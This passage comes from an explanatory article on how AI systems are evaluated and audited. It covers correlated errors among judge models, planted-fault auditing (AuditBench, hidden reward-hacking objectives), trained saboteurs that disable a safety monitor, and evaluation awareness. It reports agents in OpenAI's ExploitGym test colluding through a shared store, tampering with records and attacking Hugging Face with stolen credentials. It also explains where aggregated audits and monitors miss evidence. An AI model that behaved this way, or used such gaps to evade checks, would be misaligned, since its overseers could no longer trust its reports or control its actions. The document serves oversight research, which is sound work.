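Many of the items were ambiguous, because Kohli had selected equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the 100 people. A judge's answer could therefore differ from that of a narrow majority and still be reasonable. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. On another task, in which judges chose the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99.

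Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. This fits a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues to replace a single large judge with a panel of smaller, varied ones. Kohli says Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

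The correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel misses the same failure. Suppose three judges each miss half of all failures. The first two miss them independently, and the third misses a failure exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it. Any two judges then miss a quarter of the failures together, as two independent judges would. But all three together also miss a quarter, while three fully independent judges would miss an eighth.

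In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found the same kind of excess among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No voting rule that picks one of the models' answers could solve those 17 problems. The 5.2% figure rests on a small number of problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and any errors in the answer key would inflate it. Chen also found that combining varied models worked better than repeatedly sampling one model of equal quality.

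### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab describe mathematically why larger panels run into a limit. They divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent and equally variable, a panel of J judges has

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J.

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is shared by all the judges. Averaging nine judges reduces the variance to 0.47 and a hundred reduces it to 0.41, but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.4.

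Disagreement among the judges depends only on the individual part of their errors. Suppose three judges all give the postal assistant 8 out of 10 for a reply that deserves a 5, because they like its apologetic tone. They agree, but each score is 3 points too high. If they instead give it 3, 5 and 7, they disagree widely, but their average is right. A company that has people review only the replies on which its judges disagree will therefore tend to miss the mistakes the judges share.

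Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses the panel to choose between replies. The reply with the highest score is often one that the judges overrate. If the panel's errors average zero and roughly follow a bell curve with variance v, it overrates the winner among K candidates by an average of at most

√(2 × v × ln K).

For the panel of nine, the limit is 0.8 points with two candidates and 1.8 with 32. Searching more candidates can still find better replies, but the winning score becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

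Afrin and Shihab also tried panels of judges on real answers to mathematics problems. A small model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and either one judge or five chose the best. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores did clearly better than a plain average. The small model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is weak evidence about panels that grade a good assistant.

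### Two kinds of judge

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three language-model judges with two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, while the language models reason before giving a verdict.

For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded material, or 84 errors per model. They then checked whether the three language models had given the same wrong verdicts. As a baseline, they calculated how often each language model gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and human grade. A general tendency to grade harshly therefore raises the baseline too.

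| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The Decider's errors on learners' essays were an exception, because the language models repeated its exact verdicts no more often than expected. But all 36 of the models' verdicts were still wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, and more than half were even further from the human grades than the Decider's.

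Some of the apparent errors may come from the human grades. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on material with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference grade looks the same as an error that all the judges share. If one employee is unusually strict about a reply, for example, every judge will appear too generous. A second reference grade with independent errors can remove this effect from the estimate. The judges and the human raters also had different instructions, which may have contributed to the apparent errors.

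The shared mistakes limited how much combining the judges could improve accuracy. In one arrangement, a decision model judged the items it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. This can beat the language model alone only if the decision model is right on enough items that the language model gets wrong. With the three inexpensive language models, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. The arrangement was more useful for saving money, matching the best language model at less than half the cost on most of the nine sets of material. Pooling all the verdicts did not clearly improve on the most accurate judge.

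### Disagreement without an answer key

Comparing judges can sometimes expose a bad one even if nobody knows the right verdicts. When two judges give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on a reply, exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

errors by judge A + errors by judge B ≥ number of disagreements.

Suppose the postal company requires both judges to be right on at least 95% of 10,000 replies, which allows each judge 500 errors. If they disagree on 1,200 replies, the company can tell without grading any of them that the judges made at least 1,200 errors between them, so at least one judge has failed.

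*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The method checks, for every possible number of correct verdicts of each kind, whether all the judges could meet the requirement. It raises an alarm if there is no case in which they all could.

In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The published counts allow both graders to have been right more than half the time for each kind of verdict, although Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that this was impossible. Suppose the first answer was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 14, and 5 were ties. GPT-4 could then have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the researchers on 4, 14 and 3. By its own logic, the method should not have raised an alarm. Compared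 with the verdicts of human experts, however, both graders did fall below half on at least one kind.

An alarm therefore proves that something is wrong, but the absence of one proves very little, because judges that make the same mistake don't disagree. This makes the method weakest at catching the errors that judges are most likely to share. It also can't identify which judge is at fault. Even with an answer key, logic alone can't settle the matter, because the key might be wrong too.

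### Errors of another kind

A second judge can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the first's. In the opening example, a second judge with a correlation of 0.4 cut the missed failures from 10% to 4.6%. A weaker checker can help more if its errors are less correlated with the first judge's. Suppose an ordinary program misses 20% of failures, but independently of the first judge. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of failures, even though the program alone misses twice as many as the second judge.

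The program might compare every quoted price with the price list. A confident tone won't make it accept a wrong price, but unexpected wording may make it reject a correct one.

Shared blind spots also matter less when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Suppose a customer wants to send 2,400 g of books inland as cheaply as possible. The assistant has to divide them into parcels, such as one of 2,000 g for €4 and another of 400 g for €2. A judge with the price list only has to add up the weights and prices to confirm that the plan works. Checking that no cheaper plan exists takes more effort. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that easier checking helps, but add that a judge may still favour solutions in a style similar to its own.

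Human graders seem less likely than models to make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human figure may be too high, because Kohli drew the ten verdicts at random from the pool for each item instead of using the same ten people throughout. This hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. People can also know things that the models don't. A postal clerk who handles parcels to Australia will recognise a false promise of overnight delivery even if every model on the panel finds it plausible.

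Models that write tests can also share blind spots, but these are harder to measure. Kim's and Goel's teams could compare wrong answers because they had questions with known answers, but no such list exists for the subjects that a tester missed. The differences between testers in the experiments with Bloom suggest some useful variety. A company can compare the failures that two testers find, but a large overlap may only mean that both tested the same things, which would make an estimate of the undiscovered faults too low.

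## Who checks the model that does the testing?

Suppose the postal company uses a model to test its assistant and wants to know how much the tester misses. It could have a second model inspect the tester's work, but then it would have to find out what the second model misses, and so on without end. Corrada-Emmanuel calls such sequences "infinite monitoring chains" and gives two reasons people get into them. Some could judge the work themselves but want to save time and money. Others can't judge it, because the model is more capable than they are or does work they don't understand.

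AI developers already face this problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess new Claude models. A model trying to undermine the company could therefore interfere with the checks on its successor. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this, but it relies on models for part of that auditing too.

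### A small trusted base

One proposed solution is bootstrapped evaluation. People check a small amount of material themselves and use it to measure how well a model tests. The model then tests far more than they could. The chain of checkers ends with this trusted base. It can consist of replies graded by employees, ordinary programs such as the postage calculator, or faults that someone has deliberately put into a system.

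Human grades can correct a judge's average score on the replies it has graded. A tester needs another kind of check because it can also fail by never sending the message that would have exposed a problem, which leaves no reply for a person to grade.

Suppose an employee spends a week making 50 faulty copies of the assistant. One copy agrees with any customer who says that parcels to Australia arrive overnight, and another forgets a parcel's weight after three messages. The testing model examines each copy without being told what is wrong with it. If the testing model does well, the company lets it hold 100,000 conversations with the real assistant. One person would need about two years just to read them.

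### Planting faults

If the tester finds 40 of the 50 planted faults, its recall, the share of existing faults it finds, is 80%. With only 50 faults, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The company also needs to include some copies without a planted fault, because a tester that reported every possible problem in every copy would have a recall of 100%.

Suppose the tester finds 12 faults in the real assistant that nobody planted. If its recall for these is also 80%, there are 12/0.8 = 15 in total, and three remain undiscovered. But the company measured the 80% only on planted faults, and employees plant faults they can describe, in parts of the product they have thought about. The tester could find 80% of those and only 20% of the faults that arise by themselves. Its 12 discoveries would then imply a total of 12/0.2 = 60, with 48 still undiscovered.

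The company can make the planted faults more realistic by copying them from old complaints, or by asking people who didn't build the tester to invent them. It should also hold some faults back while adjusting the tester. If it adjusts the tester until the tester finds all 50, the result shows little about whether the tester would find a 51st. Even with these precautions, planted faults can't show whether the tester would find kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

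### Estimating from overlap

Comparing two testers can give a rough idea of how many unplanted faults remain. Suppose one tester finds 40 faults in the real assistant, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second tester has found half of the first one's 40. If it finds half of all faults, its own 30 must be half of the total, so the assistant has 60. In general,

estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both.

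Together, the testers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, which leaves an estimated 10 undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about five faults.

The formula assumes that the second tester is no more likely to find a fault the first one found than a fault it missed. This assumption fails if the testers share blind spots. Suppose the assistant has 100 faults, and each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each tester finds 42 faults, and 33 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 53. Since the testers have found 51 between them, the company would conclude that about two remain, when the real number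 is 49.

Testers with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one mostly asks about prices and the other about delivery times, they might find only five of the same faults, and the same formula would give a total of 240. When both testers cover the same subjects, shared blind spots are the bigger risk, so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

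A second tester can also come from outside the company. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their strongest internal tests on the other's public models, partly out of concern about blind spots. The exchange put each company's models through tests its own staff had not designed, but it could still miss anything both teams had overlooked.

### Auditing games

Researchers also plant faults in whole models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,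 2026).

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the game because they now know the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough other experts as nearly impossible. A model can start afresh each time, so in July 2025 Anthropic introduced three auditing agents and measured how well they found planted flaws.

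The first agent investigated the model with the hidden objective. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data and use tools to examine its internal workings. The agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so with many agents the hard part may be recognising which finding is right.

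The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the average is a poor guide to how the agent would do on those.

The third agent had to look for problems without a description. It found seven of ten planted behaviours in hundreds of conversations, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One commenter on the post objected that the agents had missed two of the most dangerous flaws, which were doing deliberately poor research and writing programs only to pass particular tests. The commenter also asked whether a flawed model would report its own flaw when auditing a copy of itself.

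Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test the first agent, so the 42% figure may be too high for other models. The company also warns that artificial flaws may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

### AuditBench

AuditBench provides a much larger set of planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total.

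The researchers made the four versions by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of concealing it. To plant it, they trained the model either on sample conversations that showed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had behaved that way in tests. To conceal it, they used another model to extract confessions, rewrote the confessions as harmless answers and trained the target model on the rewritten answers. For half the models, the training also penalised the original confessions.

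Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if a judge model decided that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
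| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening the tester chose, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques make the target write something other than an ordinary reply, which can bring out material it learned to hide. A helper model generates many different prompts for these techniques. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary conversation, because the investigator often didn't use them or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have had the target continue plain text, it never tried.

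More information could make the investigator worse. With results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring a model's behaviour, it identified the model that agrees with mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without them. But it identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 investigations, down from 60. Investigators with the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often and tended to pursue ideas from the summaries. Steering targets towards honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads.

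Recall also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

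Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group better resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because they change only a small part of the model. The scoring is also generous, since an investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Someone auditing a real model has no answer key to show which guess is right.

### Looking inside a model

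Several of the AuditBench tools examine the target's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. These tools could in principle reveal something the target keeps out of its replies.

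The tools for looking inside the model worked well in some cases. One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with the activation oracle. But two of the techniques that used a helper model each succeeded in 15 attempts without looking inside the model being tested.

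Five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate only modestly on the easiest group of models, from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

The investigator often missed a problem even when its tools had found evidence of it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The raw output of such tools is also long and noisy, so the researchers had to filter it several times before the investigator could use it. Each filter can remove evidence, so each needs its own check.

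### Three saboteurs and two ordinary models

Treutlein and colleagues tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's real audit, including the person who reads the results. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and included two other models without that training. When one of the saboteurs had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it stopped the crashes by switching off the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

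He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

On its own, the automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear examples of sabotage by all three, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged them. The evidence disappeared when the system combined thousands of conversations into average scores and an overall report. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

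The comparison was difficult because even the two ordinary models misbehaved more than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells. If the ordinary models had behaved as well as those versions, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The test was easy in other ways. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which created more chances to catch them.

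The researcher also missed some evidence. One saboteur continued the plain text "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to put security holes into Anthropic's software. He could still identify that model from other conversations, but with a less obvious saboteur, that continuation might have been the only clue.

### When the target is stronger than the tester

A company may have had longer to check an older or smaller model, and so trust it more than a new one. But that model may be too weak to recognise a subtle mistake or think of the right question. Researchers have proposed several ways for a weaker judge to assess a stronger model.

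In assisted critique, a strong model points out possible flaws in an answer, and the weaker judge checks each one. Suppose the postal assistant proposes a complicated plan for sending 40 books in several parcels. A weak judge might not notice that one parcel is too heavy. But if a critic flags that parcel as weighing 2,100 g, the judge only has to add up the weights of its books to check. A critic that finds nothing, or hides what it finds, doesn't help the judge.

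In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of the weaker judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one side says the plan is the cheapest possible, the other can present a cheaper one. The method fails if both sides make the same mistake, or if the dispute depends on a point the judge can't follow.

Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. If the weaker model's mistakes follow no pattern, the strong model may learn the general rule behind the labels and become more accurate than the weaker model. But it may also learn the weaker model's consistent mistakes, such as always accepting confident replies that quote a wrong price.

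Researchers can measure how well these methods work on questions whose answers they know but the weaker model doesn't. This is another use of bootstrapped evaluation, and it has the same limitation as fault planting, because success on questions people can answer doesn't guarantee success on questions they can't.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. In their setup, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about identifying secret culprits), 10.0% when the overseer had to find a security hole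 planted in code, and 9.4% in a simulated war game. The chances were lower still for stronger targets. These figures come from curves fitted to games, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen in a real audit.

### Reading 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into a program through one weakness. Many agents received tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, about 1,200 used a shared software store to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

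METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, and more than 60 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

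The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI research model.

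Some of the work was fairly easy to verify. To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR had an analysis agent look for the point where each of 100 randomly chosen messages was written. The agent found the exact action for 93 and a likely or certain author for another six. That left one message untraced, which puts the 95% upper bound on the untraced share at about 4.7%. This is consistent with METR's estimate that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. Some of those agents' activity was still missing because transcripts had gaps or ended early.

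The investigators also had to reconstruct when most actions took place. To test their method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. They also compared their times for 20 actions with OpenAI's records and found differences of no more than a few minutes.

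The investigators found it much harder to verify the analysis agents' reports on other agents' behaviour. They read selected passages themselves, but often needed a lot of context to understand them, and didn't have time to read all the analysis. They discovered some errors late. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

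An early search for deception missed a technique that agents had used to make their records show a different command from the one that ran. The investigators came across the technique in a later analysis and added a search for tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. Another search, for agents that had considered alerting a person, returned ten examples, but only three to six were real.

A second reading by the same model did not always help. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that reported this didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, given that other agents on the message board had approved it.

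METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Planting known examples of deception in the transcripts could show how many a model misses by accident when it reads them. This would be less useful against deliberate concealment, because a model that recognised the planted examples could report them and leave out the real ones.

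## Do test results carry over to real use?

Test results can fail to predict how a model will behave with customers, even when the tester is careful and the judge is accurate. Customers may send messages unlike any in the tests, or the model may detect a test and behave differently in it. Running more tests of the same kind solves neither problem.

### One message in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the postal company's customers ask about customs forms. The assistant gives half of them wrong advice but answers all other messages acceptably, so its failure rate is 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000. Nobody on the test team thinks of customs forms, so all 10,000 of the team's test messages pass. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, about a seventeenth of the true rate. With a million such messages, the bound would fall to 3 in a million, even further from the true rate.

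A random sample of 600 real customer messages would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem by producing at least one failure. Weighting the results could correct for a suite with too few customs questions, but not for one with none.

Test messages can also differ from real ones in form. Many evaluations use tidy prompts that ask for visible reasoning and strict formatting, whereas users typically send short queries (Ahmed, 2025).

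Real use also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rates often varied more while one model was in use than they did when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the instructions. Whatever the cause, a result from one month may be out of date by the next.

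### Asking the model

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask which it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

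The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility unless someone asks. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper estimate. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly points out that asking a model afterwards does not show whether it recognised the test while answering.

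Models may recognise a test by little more than its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used 5,733 prompts designed to separate a benchmark's format from its context. The best open model scored only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing.

### Reading its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and researchers can search it for remarks about tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental run, part of the development of o3, that trained the model's capabilities before any safety training. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the training included no alignment tasks.

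On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI also counted a wider category, metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

Williams and colleagues compared the measures on one model, GPT-5.2. The replayed conversations in their results are tests that OpenAI built from real conversations:

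| Material | Model calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

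When asked whether it was being tested, the model recognised nearly every traditional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. During alignment tests, it mentioned being tested much less often in its own reasoning. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Outside researchers can't always check a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. For many of the models in *Propensity Inference* (2026), the reasoning was unavailable or only summarised. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. In one scenario about falsified records, reasoning about oversight (metagaming) fell from 54.9% of responses late in the experimental run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave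 well for the right reasons or had stopped mentioning oversight.

### Probing its internal activity

Researchers can use a linear probe to look in a model's activations for awareness that it is being tested. They record the activations for prompts they have labelled as tests or as real use, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they can measure how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it.

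Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such a probe for Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. It reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of examples. They then applied it to four sets of prompts that other researchers had used to test for deception. The probe classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in each set, respectively, as test-like. The 37% set contained short descriptions of situations that could plausibly occur in real life.

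A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models and found at least one layer in each where the AUROC exceeded 0.7. In the same models, at least 93.9% of responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the probe's score and the awareness expressed in the response stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. A team that uses only the probe could therefore reach a different conclusion from a team that only examines the responses.

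### The latest system cards

Developers report some of these measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 10% to 15% of its audit conversations, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The post also says Apollo Research found early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

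For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each audit conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card includes almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

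Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon leaves the same question open. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reads the report as showing much higher awareness of being tested than before, with mixed evidence on whether this affected the results.

### When awareness changes behaviour

Let a be the share of test conversations that a model recognises as tests, g its failure rate in those, and f its failure rate in conversations that it takes to be real. The company then measures a failure rate of

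a × g + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose the postal assistant recognises 80% of the tests and fails in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real. If it never fails when it recognises a test, the company measures a failure rate of 1% instead of 5%. If it fails equally often in both cases, the company measures the correct 5%. But if the assistant misjudges what the testers want and fails in 10% of the conversations it recognises as tests, the company measures 9%.

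To estimate how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior, researchers can tell the model that it is in a test and leave everything else unchanged. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, added such a note to every prompt. The bias shrank in almost all the models and nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that the models had mostly not been treating the original prompts as tests, since the note would otherwise have changed little.

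*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable models did a task that tempts agents to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An explicit note may also have a stronger effect than a suspicion the model forms, because it can remind the model to behave well.

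*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that altering activations linked to test awareness significantly affected how safely reasoning models behaved, but that the effect varied by model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing remarks about tests in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on the models' answers.

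Models that mention being tested also tend to refuse more requests and score higher on safety, according to research reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). That correlation alone doesn't show that awareness causes the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request could prompt both a refusal and a remark that it looks like a test.

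In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, models' awareness of being tested went with worse results. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

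The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warnings as part of an attack. The test situations only roughly matched the real ones, so differences between the situations may explain some of the gap between test and real use.

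### Scenarios written by models

A tester model can write thousands of scenarios, but they may be easier to recognise as tests than those written by people. One reason to expect this is that Petri's simulated users ask far more questions than real users do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being tested as a limit on fixed tests. Infobae reports from it that newer models detect inconsistent tool results, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Newer models may therefore recognise an environment as artificial when earlier ones did not.

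Human-written tests are not always realistic, however. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the AIME problems, which come from a mathematics competition, and all the SWE-bench tasks, which come from real fault reports. None of these studies compared human-written and model-written versions of the same scenarios, so they can't isolate the effect of who wrote them.

Li and colleagues found that how real a transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote the replies. They had six models judge transcripts from real use that contained replies from different models. On average, the judges took the transcripts for tests 41% of the time when the replies came from Claude Opus, 53% for GPT and 60% for Gemini. The difference came mainly from the models' writing style.

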